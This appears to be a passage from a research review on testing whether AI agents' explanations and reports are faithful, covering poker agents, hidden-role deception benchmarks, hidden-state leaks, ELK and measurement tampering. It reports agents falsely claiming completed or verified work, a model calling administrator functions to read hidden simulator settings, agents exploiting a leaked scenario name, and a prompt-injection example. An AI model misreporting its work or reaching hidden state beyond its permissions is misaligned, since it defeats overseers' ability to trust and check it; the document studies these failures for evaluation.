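In one misapplication, Haiku put its equity at 0.42 and its pot odds at 0.167. The rule requires a raise, but Haiku called, explaining that its hand was too marginal to raise against several opponents. Of the 218 misapplications, 99.5% erred toward caution like this. Yufeng Wang argues that a model that couldn't compare two numbers would make mistakes in both directions, so cautious language must be overriding Haiku's calculation.

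However, the instructions supplied the exact wording of this rule and told Haiku to write it on the form. Haiku's call may also have been good poker, because pot odds show whether calling is better than folding but not whether raising is better still. Its comment about a marginal hand openly gave a reason for departing from the rule, and may be a more faithful account of the decision than the rule Haiku copied.

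The rule also creates more opportunities for cautious errors than for bold ones. When nobody has bet, there is nothing to call and the pot odds are zero, so the rule requires a raise with any hand that has more than a 5% chance of winning. Checking an average hand therefore counts as a cautious error. Errors would split evenly between cautious and bold only if the rule called for folds about as often as raises.

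In another run, half the seats received an extra instruction to apply the rule mechanically, without second-guessing it. Misapplications fell from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%, and agreement with the reference action rose from 60.6% to 68.8%. Yufeng Wang sees this as evidence that Haiku was hedging. The same changes could also have occurred if Haiku had treated the rule only as something to write down until it was told to obey it.

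The same ambiguity affects another result. One set of instructions in the main runs told agents to fold if equity was below the pot odds and to "call or raise" if it was above. These instructions did not reliably bring the agents' actions closer to the reference. But the reference requires a raise whenever equity is well above the pot odds, so an agent could follow its instructions by calling and still be marked wrong.

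As Yufeng Wang points out, comparing a decision with the agent's own form doesn't require a correct reference policy. But the study looked for misapplications only among decisions that differed from the reference action, and it used simulated equity to decide which estimates were wrong. A different reference would have produced a different set of errors to sort.

### Predicting moves in edited states

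An explanation also implies how the agent would act in other situations, so replaying a hand with a different card can expose an agent that folds to every bet, whatever reason it gives.

*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a score. It uses Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game similar to Minecraft, and three policies trained by trial and error. One seeks diamonds, one hoards items and one avoids attacking monsters. A language model then explains a policy's choices, such as making a pickaxe instead of a sword.

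To score an explanation, a second language model reads it and writes five predictions. Each contains a claim from the explanation, a change to the game state that would test the claim, and the action the policy should take after the change if the claim is true. For example, if the claim is that the policy is making a pickaxe to mine iron, the change might be to remove the iron, and the prediction would be a different action. Software makes each change and runs the policy on the edited state. The score is the share of predictions that match the policy's actual choices, so no language model decides whether a prediction was right.

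Kim and colleagues used the score to evaluate their own method, FAX, on 41 questions. FAX drafts an explanation, splits it into claims, tests doubtful claims on edited states, and removes those that fail. Its explanations scored 0.46. Similar explanations without the testing step scored 0.17, and those from a language model with no access to the policy scored 0.14. A plain display of the analysis tools' output scored 0.20, the highest among the other methods.

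The language model with no access to the policy wrote explanations that scored 0.99 for fluency and also scored high for relevance and informativeness, even though most of its predictions failed. Asking the model to reflect on its draft without running any tests left its prediction score almost unchanged at 0.18.

These explanations describe a separate policy, so the results don't show whether language models explain their own moves faithfully. An evaluator could apply the same test to an LLM agent by editing the text it receives. However, the Crafter test treats the policy as having one fixed action for each state, while the agents in TriEx changed about a quarter of their moves when the experimenters reran them. An evaluator would therefore need repeated runs to compare how often each action occurs before and after an edit.

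### Easy predictions

A high score may also mean that the predictions were easy. Suppose an agent that always folds says that it folded because the odds were poor. If the test makes the odds even worse, the agent folds again, as its explanation implies, and the explanation passes. It fails only if the test makes the odds good. Each explanation is tested on predictions drawn from it, so one that mentions a few simple habits may get an easier test.

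Kim and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest adding a fixed set of test states for all explanations. For now, they advise reading the score together with a rating of how informative the explanation is.

FAX may have a further advantage because it uses the same state-editing tool as the scorer. If it finds that the policy still moves left without any wood, it can include this in the explanation, and the scorer may then test the same edit. In an experiment on tabular data, Kim and colleagues reduced the credit for predictions that repeated an edit described in the explanation, but they describe no such reduction for Crafter. They also note that they did not compare FAX with a method that runs the policy equally often without targeting particular claims.

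On the tabular data, a model could also score well without giving a faithful explanation. The task was to explain programs that predict outcomes such as whether a patient has diabetes. A random explanation would score about 0.50, but a language model that had never queried the programs scored 0.74, probably because it had already learned that high glucose suggests diabetes. When Kim and colleagues removed the most important feature from each program and retrained it, the model's score fell to 0.60 in their table, or 0.68 in their text. FAX scored 0.70 before the change and 0.71 after.

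A better measure would count only the predictions that the explanation made possible. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) does this by having people and language models predict a model's answers before and after reading its explanation. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) likewise scores explanations by how much they improve another model's predictions. Explanations helped for every model it evaluated, even compared with what an outside observer could work out. Both papers test answers to questions, so they don't show that explanations of moves in games are equally useful.

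### What passing a test establishes

Suppose the agent with the Queen faces the opponent who bets every King but only one Jack in ten. It writes that its pot odds are 0.25 and its equity is 0.09, so it folds. Both numbers are right, so the explanation is consistent with the state of the game. But the agent that folds every hand could write the same numbers, especially if its prompt supplied them.

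The fold also follows from the numbers, so the explanation is consistent with the move. The agent that always folds passes this test too. An agent can choose an action first and then find a calculation that supports it, and one that does this well would pass more often than an honest agent that makes careless mistakes.

Changing the pot size can test this agent's explanation. With more than ten chips in the pot, the pot odds drop below 0.09 and the explanation implies a call. If the agent calls when the pot is larger than that and folds when it is smaller, across many pot sizes and cards, the explanation predicts its behavior well, which helps anyone deciding when to rely on the agent.

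Passing this kind of test still doesn't show that the agent calculated the odds. A model might have learned from many hands of poker which pots are worth calling, and make the same choices without calculating them. It would pass every such test, as would an agent that does calculate the odds, but the explanation would be faithful only for the agent that calculates.

An evaluator can test the decision process more directly by editing the model's reasoning instead of the game. Lanham and colleagues, in a 2023 study cited by Yufeng Wang, cut reasoning short, paraphrased it or inserted mistakes to see how the answers changed. In the poker form, an evaluator could replace an equity of 0.09 with 0.60 and let the model continue. If it still folded, the number on the form probably did not drive the decision. If it called, the number can influence the decision once it is written down, but the model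 might not use equity at all when it doesn't have to fill in a form.

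## Telling lies from mistakes

The poker agents explained their moves to an evaluator and gained nothing by giving false explanations. In hidden-role games, agents also speak to one another, and some win by misleading the others. When a Werewolf player makes a false claim about someone's role, we can tell from the log that the claim is false, but not whether the player was lying.

### What was said, believed and true

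Classifying a public statement requires knowing what the speaker said, what the speaker believed, and what was true. A falsehood is an untrue statement, whatever the speaker believed. An error is a falsehood that the speaker believed. A speaker lies by saying something it believes to be false in order to make others believe it.

A spoken bluff has the same pattern as a lie, but the rules of the game encourage it. A werewolf, for example, can hardly play its role without claiming to be a villager. An evaluator can therefore tell a bluff from a lie by checking the rules, without knowing anything more about the speaker's state of mind.

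| Speaker and statement | What the speaker believes | What is the case | Kind of statement | Checked against the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Villager: "Ben is a werewolf" | Ben is a werewolf | Ben is a werewolf | honest and correct | true |
| Villager: "Ben is a werewolf" | Ben is a werewolf | Ben is a villager | error | false |
| Villager: "Ben is a werewolf" | Ben is a villager | Ben is a villager | lie | false |
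| Villager: "Ben is a werewolf" | Ben is a villager | Ben is a werewolf | lie that happens to be true | true |
| Werewolf: "I am a villager" | it is a werewolf | it is a werewolf | bluff (a lie the rules invite) | false |

The transcript shows what the speaker said, and the environment state shows what was true, but neither records what the speaker believed. Checking statements against the state therefore can't distinguish an honest mistake from a lie. It also misses deception when the statement happens to be true, as when a villager accuses another player only to divert suspicion and turns out to be right.

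Beliefs also come in degrees. Suppose a villager thinks Ben is 40% likely to be a werewolf and every other player is less likely. "Ben is a werewolf" is the villager's best guess, although the villager thinks it is probably false. The definition of honesty in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) treats a question as a request for the speaker's best guess, so the accusation would count as honest. An evaluator who counts a statement as honest only if the speaker thinks it is more likely true than false would call it a lie.

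### Two substitutes for the speaker's belief

Evaluators can use the information the game gave the speaker as one recordable substitute for the speaker's belief. A werewolf learns its role at the start, so an evaluator can classify its denial of that role as a lie without questioning it. An ordinary villager learns only its own role, so its false accusation of another player may be sincere.

*Can MLLMs Read the Room?* (2025) applies this standard to transcripts of Werewolf games. It labels each statement true or false by comparing it with what the speaker privately knew at that moment, or neutral if that knowledge isn't enough to decide, as with "I think Paul is suspicious." This avoids calling sincere guesses lies, but it leaves most accusations unclassified.

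A later version of *Can MLLMs Read the Room?* adds a rule for outdated information, because players in this variant can swap cards at night. If a seer saw a villager's card and someone swapped it afterwards, the seer's report still counts as true. By the same logic, a werewolf would be lying if it claimed to be a villager after someone had secretly swapped its card for a villager's, even though the claim had become true.

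What the game has shown a player is a poor substitute for what the player believes when the player forgets or misreads it. *QUACK* (2026) checked players' claims against the engine's log in 270 games in which Geese try to identify the Ducks among them. The Geese's role gives them no reason to lie, yet their truthfulness on claims the log could check was only 76.8%. An evaluator who assumed that players always know what they have seen would count many of these mistakes as lies.

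Role information can also miss deception that involves no false statement. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski, 2026) analyzed 1,100 games of Among Us, in which impostors hide among a crew. Deception was mainly equivocation, with few outright lies. In *QUACK*, by contrast, the Ducks told blunt lies that the log directly contradicted. The method may partly explain the difference, because a check that starts from verifiable claims leaves out vague ones.

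The other substitute is the speaker's private report, which can help tell whether an accusation is a lie or a mistake when role information can't. If a villager privately gives Ben a 10% chance of being a werewolf and then declares that Ben is one, the accusation is probably a lie. Karpov's software for Mafia, which questions a copy of each player after every remark, could supply such reports.

A private report fails if the agent misstates its belief, for example by keeping up its cover story even when no other player can see the answer. The report is especially hard to interpret when the question is "Were you being deceptive?", because the agent must also decide what counts as deception.

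### Deception by the speaker's own account

*WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025) uses that question as its standard. Its version of Werewolf has four villagers, two werewolves, a seer and a doctor who can protect one player each night. After every public statement, the speaker privately reports whether the statement was deceptive, how confident it is in that judgment, and which of four kinds of deception it used. The other players also judge the statement and rate their suspicion from 0 to 1.

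The four kinds of deception are omission, distortion, misdirection and fabrication. Only fabrication has to involve something entirely false. In the paper's breakdown by kind, speakers labeled 284 statements deceptive, of which 129 were omissions and 28 were fabrications. If the labels are right, a check for outright falsehoods would miss most of the deception.

The main results cover 7,320 statements in 100 games. Werewolves made deceptive statements in 31% of their turns. When listeners called a statement deceptive, this matched the speaker's own report 71% to 73% of the time (precision). The listeners' overall accuracy was 52%.

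The paper's detailed results don't match the 31% figure, and the paper doesn't reconcile them. In a table covering 324 statements, werewolves labeled 56 of their 74 statements deceptive (76%), and villagers labeled 107 of their 150 (71%). The gap is small enough that it could be chance, so in this table the label hardly distinguishes werewolves, who must deceive, from villagers, who have little reason to.

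Agarwal and colleagues explain that villagers often admit to hedging or cautious omissions. A villager who keeps quiet about a weak suspicion may report an omission, although few people would call that a lie. The label therefore seems closer to a measure of holding back than of lying.

In the paper's counts, 1,228 of 1,711 listener judgments concerned statements that the speaker had labeled deceptive. A listener who called every statement deceptive would therefore have had an accuracy and a precision of 72%. That matches the listeners' reported precision and beats their accuracy, which the paper reports as 52% although its counts imply 57%. The listeners' suspicion ratings had Brier scores of 0.26 to 0.29, worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%.

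These results could arise because listeners can't recognize deception or because speakers apply the label inconsistently. The comparison can't show which, because it treats the speaker's report as the correct answer. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the reports are subjective and that asking for them may affect how agents play. Listeners' judgments also feed into running suspicion scores that influence later decisions.

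Comparing suspicion with the assigned roles avoids relying on the self-reports. Suspicion of werewolves rose from about 52% to 62% over the rounds, while suspicion of villagers stayed near 45%. This suggests that listeners learned something about who the werewolves were, but it doesn't show that they caught any particular lie.

### Deception by its effect on listeners

An evaluator can also check whether listeners end up further from the truth. *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (2026) does this in Werewolf by measuring observers' beliefs about the accuser and the accused before and after each accusation.

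*Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems* (Mirakhor, 2026), a master's thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, measures how beliefs change in Among Us. For its benchmark, AmongUs-X, 21 models from seven families played 8,718 games. Each game has five to seven players, including one or two impostors. Crewmates win by completing their tasks or voting out every impostor. Impostors win by killing crewmates until the sides are equal in number, or by surviving until time runs out.

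In each meeting, players discuss what they have seen and then vote. The software prompts each player for its beliefs before anyone speaks and again just before the vote. The player gives the probability that each other player is an impostor, and states how it is inclined to vote.

Some false statements came from faulty memory rather than deception. When agents kept free-form notes as their memory, they referred to rooms they had never visited at a rate of 64.5% per meeting. AmongUs-X gives them a fixed form for recording what they have seen, which cut the rate to 7.8%. Without the form, much of the apparent lying would have been memory errors.

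Mirakhor defines eight measures:

| Measure | What it captures |
|---|---|
| Detection accuracy | how well a player's beliefs match the true roles |
| Deceptive efficacy | how far crewmates' suspicion of an impostor falls during a meeting |
| Social influence | how far the group's voting intentions shift |
| Belief volatility | how far one player's beliefs shift |
| Intra-faction consensus | how closely one side agrees on whom to vote for |
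| Alibi grounding | how well the rooms a player claims match the rooms it visited |
| Zero-shot coordination | how far teammates spread out and support one another's location claims |
| Objective-viability tradeoff | how well a player combines progress toward its goal with survival |

Alibi grounding comes closest to a direct check against the log, but a low score isn't evidence of a lie. The score is the number of rooms that a player both claimed and visited, divided by the number it claimed or visited. A crewmate who visited four rooms but mentions only two of them scores 0.5, the same as an impostor who visited two rooms and claims those plus two it never entered. When each model played against itself, crewmates averaged only 0.48 to 0.65, depending on the model.

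Deceptive efficacy is the main measure of deception. Let *bⱼ*(*i*) be the probability that crewmate *j* gives to player *i* being an impostor. For an impostor *i*, the score is

Δ*Sᵢ* = average over crewmates *j* of [*bⱼ*(*i*) before discussion − *bⱼ*(*i*) after discussion].

If three crewmates put their suspicion at 0.40, 0.30 and 0.50 before the meeting and 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40 after it, the falls are 0.20, 0 and 0.10, so the score is their average, 0.10. The calculation doesn't need a report of the speaker's honesty, because the log identifies the impostor and the listeners report their own suspicion. But the score measures the effect on listeners, so a lie that nobody believes scores zero and a true but misleading remark can score high.

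All 21 models had negative scores when playing against themselves, from −0.167 to −0.005. Crewmates left the average meeting more suspicious of the impostor than before. Mirakhor concludes that impostors win without deceiving anyone.

That conclusion is too strong, because sensible listeners produce negative scores even when the impostor deceives well. Suppose a crewmate has two suspects, each 50% likely to be the impostor. After the discussion, the crewmate assigns 70% to one and 30% to the other, and such judgments are right 70% of the time. The crewmate's average suspicion of the real impostor rises from 0.50 to 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, which gives a score of −0.08. If listeners update correctly, even a perfect impostor can average no better than zero, which happens when the listeners learn nothing.

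The score also covers the whole meeting, including what witnesses say. The simulator checks location claims and sometimes marks one as a detected lie in listeners' prompts, which gives them more evidence. An experimenter could isolate the effect of the impostor's words by replaying the same meeting without them and comparing the listeners' final beliefs.

Playing a model against itself also makes its deception score harder to interpret, because a model that detects impostors well must deceive equally good detectors when it plays the impostor. Across the 21 models, detection skill and deceptive efficacy had a correlation of −0.75. The simulator gave impostors ready-made cover stories to choose from, so the scores don't show how well a model would deceive without them.

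### Why ratings based on wins missed it

Mirakhor next ran 6,798 games that paired different models, 20 in all, and rated each model separately as crewmate and as impostor. The rating is the log odds of winning in that role, log[*p* / (1 − *p*)], where *p* is the model's win rate. If winning reflects the skill the role requires, a model's crewmate rating should rise with its skill at detection, and its impostor rating with its skill at deception.

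Crewmates' ratings correlated at 0.81 with detection skill, but impostors' ratings correlated at only 0.22 with deceptive efficacy. Two other rating systems, Bradley–Terry and TrueSkill, gave 0.19 and 0.17 for impostors. Both use the same wins and losses, so they add no information about what crewmates believed.

Two impostors can have the same win rate even if one talks its way out of suspicion and the other kills quickly and barely speaks. The measure that combines kills and survival had a higher correlation with impostors' ratings, at 0.47. Part of that correlation follows from the rules, since impostors win by killing and surviving. Role also mattered more than the choice of model in many matchups. In 26 of the 37 pairs of models that played each other in both roles, the crewmates' side did better whichever model played it.

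The results don't rule out a link between deception and winning. The thesis gives a 95% interval of −0.10 to 0.42 for the correlation of 0.22, calculated by resampling games and meetings. Treating the 20 models as a sample instead widens the interval to roughly −0.25 to 0.60, so the link could be substantial. But a high impostor rating is still poor evidence that a model deceives well.

### What another player does not know

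To plan a lie, a speaker has to consider what the listener doesn't know. Lupu, Willi and Foerster (2025), in *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind*, test whether models can do this in a word game. Alice and Bob share four keywords that Eve, an eavesdropper, doesn't know. Each turn, Alice gives hints to a three-digit code that refers to these words, and Bob and Eve both try to guess the code.

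In one test, Alice has to predict Eve's guess. Every model tested except Llama 3.1-70B predicted that Eve would get the code right on nearly every turn, but she was right only about 52% of the time. The models predicted this even on the first turn, when Eve can only guess among 24 codes. Reminding them that Eve didn't know the keywords did not help. They seem to have answered as if Eve had Alice's information.

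The other tests adapt an experiment in which children see a sweet box, learn that it contains pencils, and say what they or another child first thought was inside. Here the model plays Eve and guesses the keywords. In separate prompts, the experimenters reveal the keywords and ask what Eve, or a second eavesdropper, would have guessed beforehand. To pass the weak version, the model only has to avoid naming the real keywords, and most models did well. In the strong version, it has to give exactly its original guess, and no model passed more than 10% of the time.

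The strong version may be too strict, since a model can recognize that Eve didn't know the words and still make a different wrong guess. The test with Alice is better evidence, though it covers only models from 2025 or earlier. *Do LLMs Strategically Reveal, Conceal, and Infer Information?* (Karabag, Sobotka and Topcu, 2026) found that models playing The Chameleon often give away the secret word, and the same difficulty might help explain why.

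## Errors that depend on who can see the state

In the Decrypto test, models predicted the eavesdropper's guesses as if she knew Alice's keywords. Evaluators can also lose track of who can see what. If an agent sees the hidden state, its accurate beliefs no longer show that it inferred anything. A judge who knows the hidden state may fault a reasonable belief because it proved false. Hiding the state from the judge avoids this, but the judge may then accept a false report because it reads well. Some facts are never recorded, so the evaluator has to supply an answer that others may dispute.

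### When the agent can see it

*CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has language models design a drone to survive missions under hidden conditions. The agent sets the protection of seven parts, sends out up to 200 test drones in small batches, and submits a final design, which the simulator tests with 1,000 more drones. In some scenarios, a working antenna helps the enemy find the drone, so most of the drones that return have broken antennas. An agent that responds by reinforcing the antenna makes the drone less likely to survive.

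Some of the agents' final reports were suspiciously well informed. Chen and colleagues traced this to the API through which the agents sent commands to the simulator, which included the scenario's name in one of its replies. One agent concluded from a name ending in "env_shift" that conditions would change between its experiments and the final test, although none of its data showed this.

Across the 13 affected models, 20% to 62% of the final reports repeated the hidden name. In those trials, the drones' survival rate was 9 to 28 percentage points higher, depending on the model, than after Chen and colleagues removed the name, with an average gain of 18.5 points. The share of reports that repeated the name only roughly indicates how many agents used the leak, since an agent can use a name without repeating it. The name may not explain the entire gain. GLM-5.1's survival rate was 94% with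 the name and 66% without it, but Chen and colleagues calculate that the best possible designs survive 78% to 85% of the time.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro went further in runs where it could execute commands, listing everything the API could do and calling administrators' functions that returned the true settings. The isolation that Gao and colleagues built into their Werewolf software stops an agent from following an object reference back to the engine, but it wouldn't stop one that can reach the engine over a network or open a log file from an earlier run. Chen and colleagues masked the name and cut off access to the administrators' functions before collecting their main results.

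### A simple test for leaks

The view that Gao and colleagues' software builds for a player should not depend on roles the player cannot know. An evaluator can test this by taking a villager's turn, swapping the roles of two other players inside the engine, and building the view again. If the villager has seen nothing that distinguishes the two cases, the two texts should be identical. This test doesn't call the model, so it can run at every decision.

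An agent with tools may see more than the text, so the evaluator also has to compare its behavior across hidden states. In the hand of Kuhn poker, the agent would hold the Queen, check and face a bet in every run, while the opponent would hold the King in half the runs and the Jack in the other half. The software has to force the bet, because otherwise the opponent would sometimes check and the agent would see a different history. The agent's calling rate and its stated probability of a King should be the same for both cards, apart from sampling noise. With 200 runs per card and a calling rate near 50%, a difference in calling rate has to reach about ten percentage points to be two standard errors from zero. With 800 runs per card, it has to reach about five.

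Computer security researchers use the same kind of comparison. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives the example of an agent that summarizes an email in which an attacker has hidden an instruction. Two runs use the same email but different secret account numbers. In each, the agent makes an outside request that contains the account number, so an observer can tell the runs apart. The program the agent was supposed to follow makes no request, so the agent caused the leak. In a game, the secret leaks from the engine to the agent instead, but comparing two runs that differ only in the secret exposes the leak in the same way.

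The evaluator should hold fixed only what the agent is supposed to see. In CausalGame, a test that also kept the scenario's name the same would have found nothing. The test also misses clues that stay the same from game to game. If a Werewolf program always gave the first three seats to the werewolves, an agent that had learned this would accuse the same players in both runs and pass. The evaluator can catch this by asking the agent for its beliefs before anyone acts. Over many games, guesses made then should be no more accurate than the information the agent was dealt allows.

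### When the judge can see it

People who learn how something turned out tend to overestimate how likely it was beforehand, which psychologists call hindsight bias. In the poker example, a judge who knows that the opponent had the Jack may call the agent's 70% estimate for the King a mistake, although the posterior against an equilibrium opponent is 75%. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) makes the same point about scoring decisions against an answer key based on outcomes.

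There is little direct evidence on whether language models that judge agents have this bias. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) tested for it with short everyday stories with two possible outcomes each. The models estimated how likely each outcome was using only the story. In separate calls, Jhang told them which outcome had occurred, instructed them to set it aside, and asked what they would have predicted.

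All four model configurations that Jhang formally tested for hindsight bias shifted slightly in the opposite direction, giving the known outcome lower estimates than they had originally. Leaving out the instruction to ignore the outcome raised estimates by 3.9 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 5.5, but by less than one point for Gemini 3.8 Flash at its high setting. The models may have overcorrected when told to ignore the outcome, or the wording may have had some other effect. Jhang does not identify the cause. However, a 2026 study of clinical timelines by Matsuura and colleagues, which Jhang cites, found shifts consistent with hindsight bias.

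An evaluator can prevent the hidden state from affecting a judge's opinion of the evidence by not showing it to the judge. In STOCKTAKE, for example, the grader never saw the hidden events. The judge receives what the agent observed and said, then records each claim and whether the observations support it. A program then compares the claims with the hidden state.

However, the judge needs the agent's evidence. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) had the same LLM judges check texts with and without the source material each text was supposed to follow. On one benchmark, three judges had a balanced accuracy of 0.565 to 0.587 without the source and 0.775 to 0.795 with it. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faulty items a judge flags and the share of sound items it leaves alone, so guessing scores 0.5. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times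 as much as the cheapest, but paying more didn't make up for the missing source.

Adding a correct answer to the evidence could make the judges worse. When Kumar and colleagues placed a correct reference summary beside a news article, the judge lost 82% of the precision it had gained from the article. Many different summaries of an article are acceptable, so a difference from the reference is not necessarily an error. A reference helped on questions with a single answer. This suggests that an evaluator should give the judge the opponent's card when asking whether a claim was true, but withhold it when asking whether a belief was reasonable, since several beliefs may be reasonable. This suggestion extrapolates from summaries to games. Also, only 32 of the 81 predictions that Kumar and colleagues fixed in advance and tested met their targets.

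Some questions require a judge with full access to the state. *SOTOPIA-TOM* (2026) tests whether agents share private information only with the right people. Its judge receives every message and a table of who owns each piece of information and how sensitive it is, because it could not recognize a leak without knowing what was secret. Two of the researchers checked the judge's decisions in 30 conversations and found that 94.7% were correct.

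### Eliciting latent knowledge

If a judge can't see the state, training an agent to satisfy the judge may teach it to say what looks true. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu describe this problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021). In their main example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault that people watch through a camera. A thief could take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the lens. A model that predicts the camera's images well may have inferred that the diamond is gone, even though the image looks normal.

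To get at that knowledge, developers could train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" in cases where people know the answer. But two different reporters would do equally well in this training. One translates what the model has computed about the vault, while the other predicts what a person watching the camera would say. Their answers differ only when the camera gives an inaccurate picture. More training cases of the same kind would not distinguish them, because people can only label the cases they understand.

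A simulator's engine records where the diamond is, so researchers can hide its location from the judge, train the reporter on the judge's answers, and then use the log to score the reporter on cases where the judge is wrong. Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues built an early test along these lines in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023). Each example in their four text datasets has several measurements of whether a desired outcome occurred. Sometimes the outcome did not occur, but every measurement is positive because something interfered with them. A detection method has to tell these cases from real successes, and the researchers can check its answers because they know the true outcome. Their methods beat simple baselines on most of the datasets but left considerable room for improvement.

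A method that passes such a test may still fail elsewhere, because the researchers decide how the measurements can go wrong. For example, a method that detects a picture placed in front of a simulated camera might miss a trick that nobody thought to include.

Newer experiments show that models can learn to refuse questions when a judge wrongly rejects correct answers. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) used an LLM judge's verdicts as the reward for answering factual questions. One judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states. The model trained on its verdicts then refused to answer 98% of new questions of this kind. Changing only those 12 verdicts by hand raised another model's refusal rate from 5% to 90%.

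Wrong answers that a judge accepted did not spread in this way, because the model memorized each one only for its own question. That is somewhat reassuring, since accepting falsehoods is the error that Christiano, Cotra and Xu worry about. But the facts about capitals were separate, so there was no shared trick to learn. In the vault, a model would earn the reward every time by describing what the camera shows.

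A judge that lacks necessary information can also do harm when no training is involved. Kumar and colleagues had a model revise its answers using feedback from a judge that had not seen the instructions for those answers. The share of requirements they met fell from 84% to 70%. The share was 87% when the experimenters told the model to revise but gave it no feedback, and 90% when they gave it an accurate list of its errors.

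### Checking final reports against a sandbox

Coding agents raise the same problem in everyday use. The agent works in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment, and ends with a report of its work. A busy user may read only the report, but researchers can compare it with the files, test results and commands recorded in the sandbox.

*AgentSWE* (2026) does this for coding agents that build, modify or optimize other agents. In the modification task, 33 runs delivered a working or partly working agent, which then reported on its own actions in a set of test cases. In 13 of these runs, the record contradicted at least one of the delivered agent's claims. A single false claim was enough to count a run, so the share of claims that were false may have been much lower.

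In the other two tasks, the researchers checked the builders' reports against the record. In all nine reports that the record did not support, the builder claimed that the work was complete. The record contradicted none of the 21 reports in which builders admitted partial completion or failure. In four of the nine unsupported reports, the builder said that code worked or had passed a check, although the final version of the code, or the part in question, had never been run. The researchers did not count a report on earlier tests as false just because the finished agent failed new ones.

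Agents sometimes make false reports because they lack information. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that resumed an interrupted job with a task list implying that the earlier steps were complete. It checked off the remaining steps and declared the job finished without changing any files. Its report matched the text it had received but not the state of the project, so under the definitions used for Werewolf it was an error rather than a lie.

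In other cases, the agent had the information it needed to report accurately. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) gave agents review tasks and recorded which files they opened. In 67.9% of runs, the agent left at least one required file entirely unread. Most of these runs (59% to 96%, depending on the model) ended in a misleading report, which either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. The agent's context showed which files it had opened, so a claim of a complete review contradicted information it had. However, the figures don't separate these claims from omissions.

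An agent can also report a forecast as a result. Chen and colleagues found 39 sessions of CausalGame in which the agent declared success although its drones survived at well below the required rate. In one, before the final test had produced a result, GLM-4.7 announced that its mission was complete and that it expected to exceed the 75% target. The survival rate was 50.1%. The agent was overconfident about a result it had not yet seen. Such sessions were rare, making up about 1.5% of the total if all 30 models completed the planned three trials of 14 scenarios in both modes.

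Many unfaithful reports describe something the agent really did but overstate what it shows, according to *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026). Running a style checker, for example, doesn't establish that the program works. An evaluator who only checks whether the agent ran the command would miss the overstatement. The evaluator has to decide what state would make the broader claim true, then look for that state in the sandbox.

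An LLM judge with access to the sandbox can still be misled. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) tested judges that could read everything the agent had done, run code, query databases and inspect files. When the experimenters added a misleading cue about how an earlier screening had gone, each judge changed some correct verdicts to incorrect ones in every dataset. The experimenters could detect this because a separate program determined whether the agent had completed the task. When a program can check the claim, the evaluator has little reason to use a judge.

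### When the answer key is open to dispute

A log can record who was in a room when someone spoke, but not how each person interpreted what was said. FANToM, a 2023 benchmark by Kim and colleagues, tests models on who knows what in conversations that people join and leave. In one conversation, Collin describes his family's New Year's Eve tradition to Elena, who then leaves. Later, Nina enters and says that she is back, and Collin greets her as Elena. According to the answer key, Collin believes that Nina doesn't know about the tradition, because she was absent when he described it.

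A model that gives the opposite answer may still have understood the conversation. The answer key is based on who was present, but the model may have reasoned that Collin has mistaken Nina for Elena and would therefore expect her to know about the tradition. An evaluator could distinguish this from a failure to track who was present by first asking the model who Collin thinks he is talking to. If the model says Elena, its answer about the tradition follows from Collin's mistake.

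The record can also have gaps. In *LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind*, Kowalyshyn and Scheutz studied recordings of two-person teams in which a searcher walked through a building while a director with an incomplete map gave instructions by audio. Three language models read transcripts of six conversations and recorded what each person believed and intended after every remark. Two people did the same from the language alone. People who also watched video from the searcher's head-mounted camera and the director's screen made the answer key.

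If the searcher sees a pink box and doesn't mention it, no one can learn about the box from the transcript. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz therefore distinguish missing perception from faulty inference. The video is privileged information, in the sense used for poker, so it is fairer to compare the models with the people who worked without it.

The video still doesn't show what anyone believed, so the key depends on the annotators' interpretation. They resolved their disagreements by discussion, so their final 100% agreement doesn't show how often they disagreed at first. The key is also incomplete. If a model recorded that the searcher intended to follow the director's directions, but the key listed no new goal at that point, the model's entry counted as an unsupported belief even though it was probably true. Unsupported beliefs made up 645 of o3-mini's 1,265 recorded discrepancies, so much of its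 apparent error may be due to how little the annotators wrote down.

Language models also did the comparing, and Kowalyshyn and Scheutz checked their verdicts by hand for one conversation.

| Who tracked the beliefs | Judge | Discrepancies checked | Confirmed | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | o3-mini | 177 | 155 | 88% |
| Gemma 8.5B | Gemma 8.5B | 186 | 147 | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 528 | 383 | 73% |
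| People without the video | Claude Sonnet 4 | 187 | 98 | 52% |

Before this check, the people and Gemma seemed to have made almost the same number of mistakes. Afterwards, Gemma had made about 50% more than the people. The corrected figures are still incomplete, because the check covers only discrepancies that a judge reported, and a lenient judge would have missed more. Each model also judged its own work, so differences between the models' figures may partly reflect how each one judged.

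### Settings without a complete log

Outside a simulator, an evaluator can't change the hidden state and rerun the same case, and usually can't calculate an exact posterior. The evaluator can still withhold the outcome from a judge and compare an agent's report with whatever record exists. To make that comparison easier, *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* recommends that reports state which version of the work they describe, how the agent checked it, where the evidence is, and what remains unverified.

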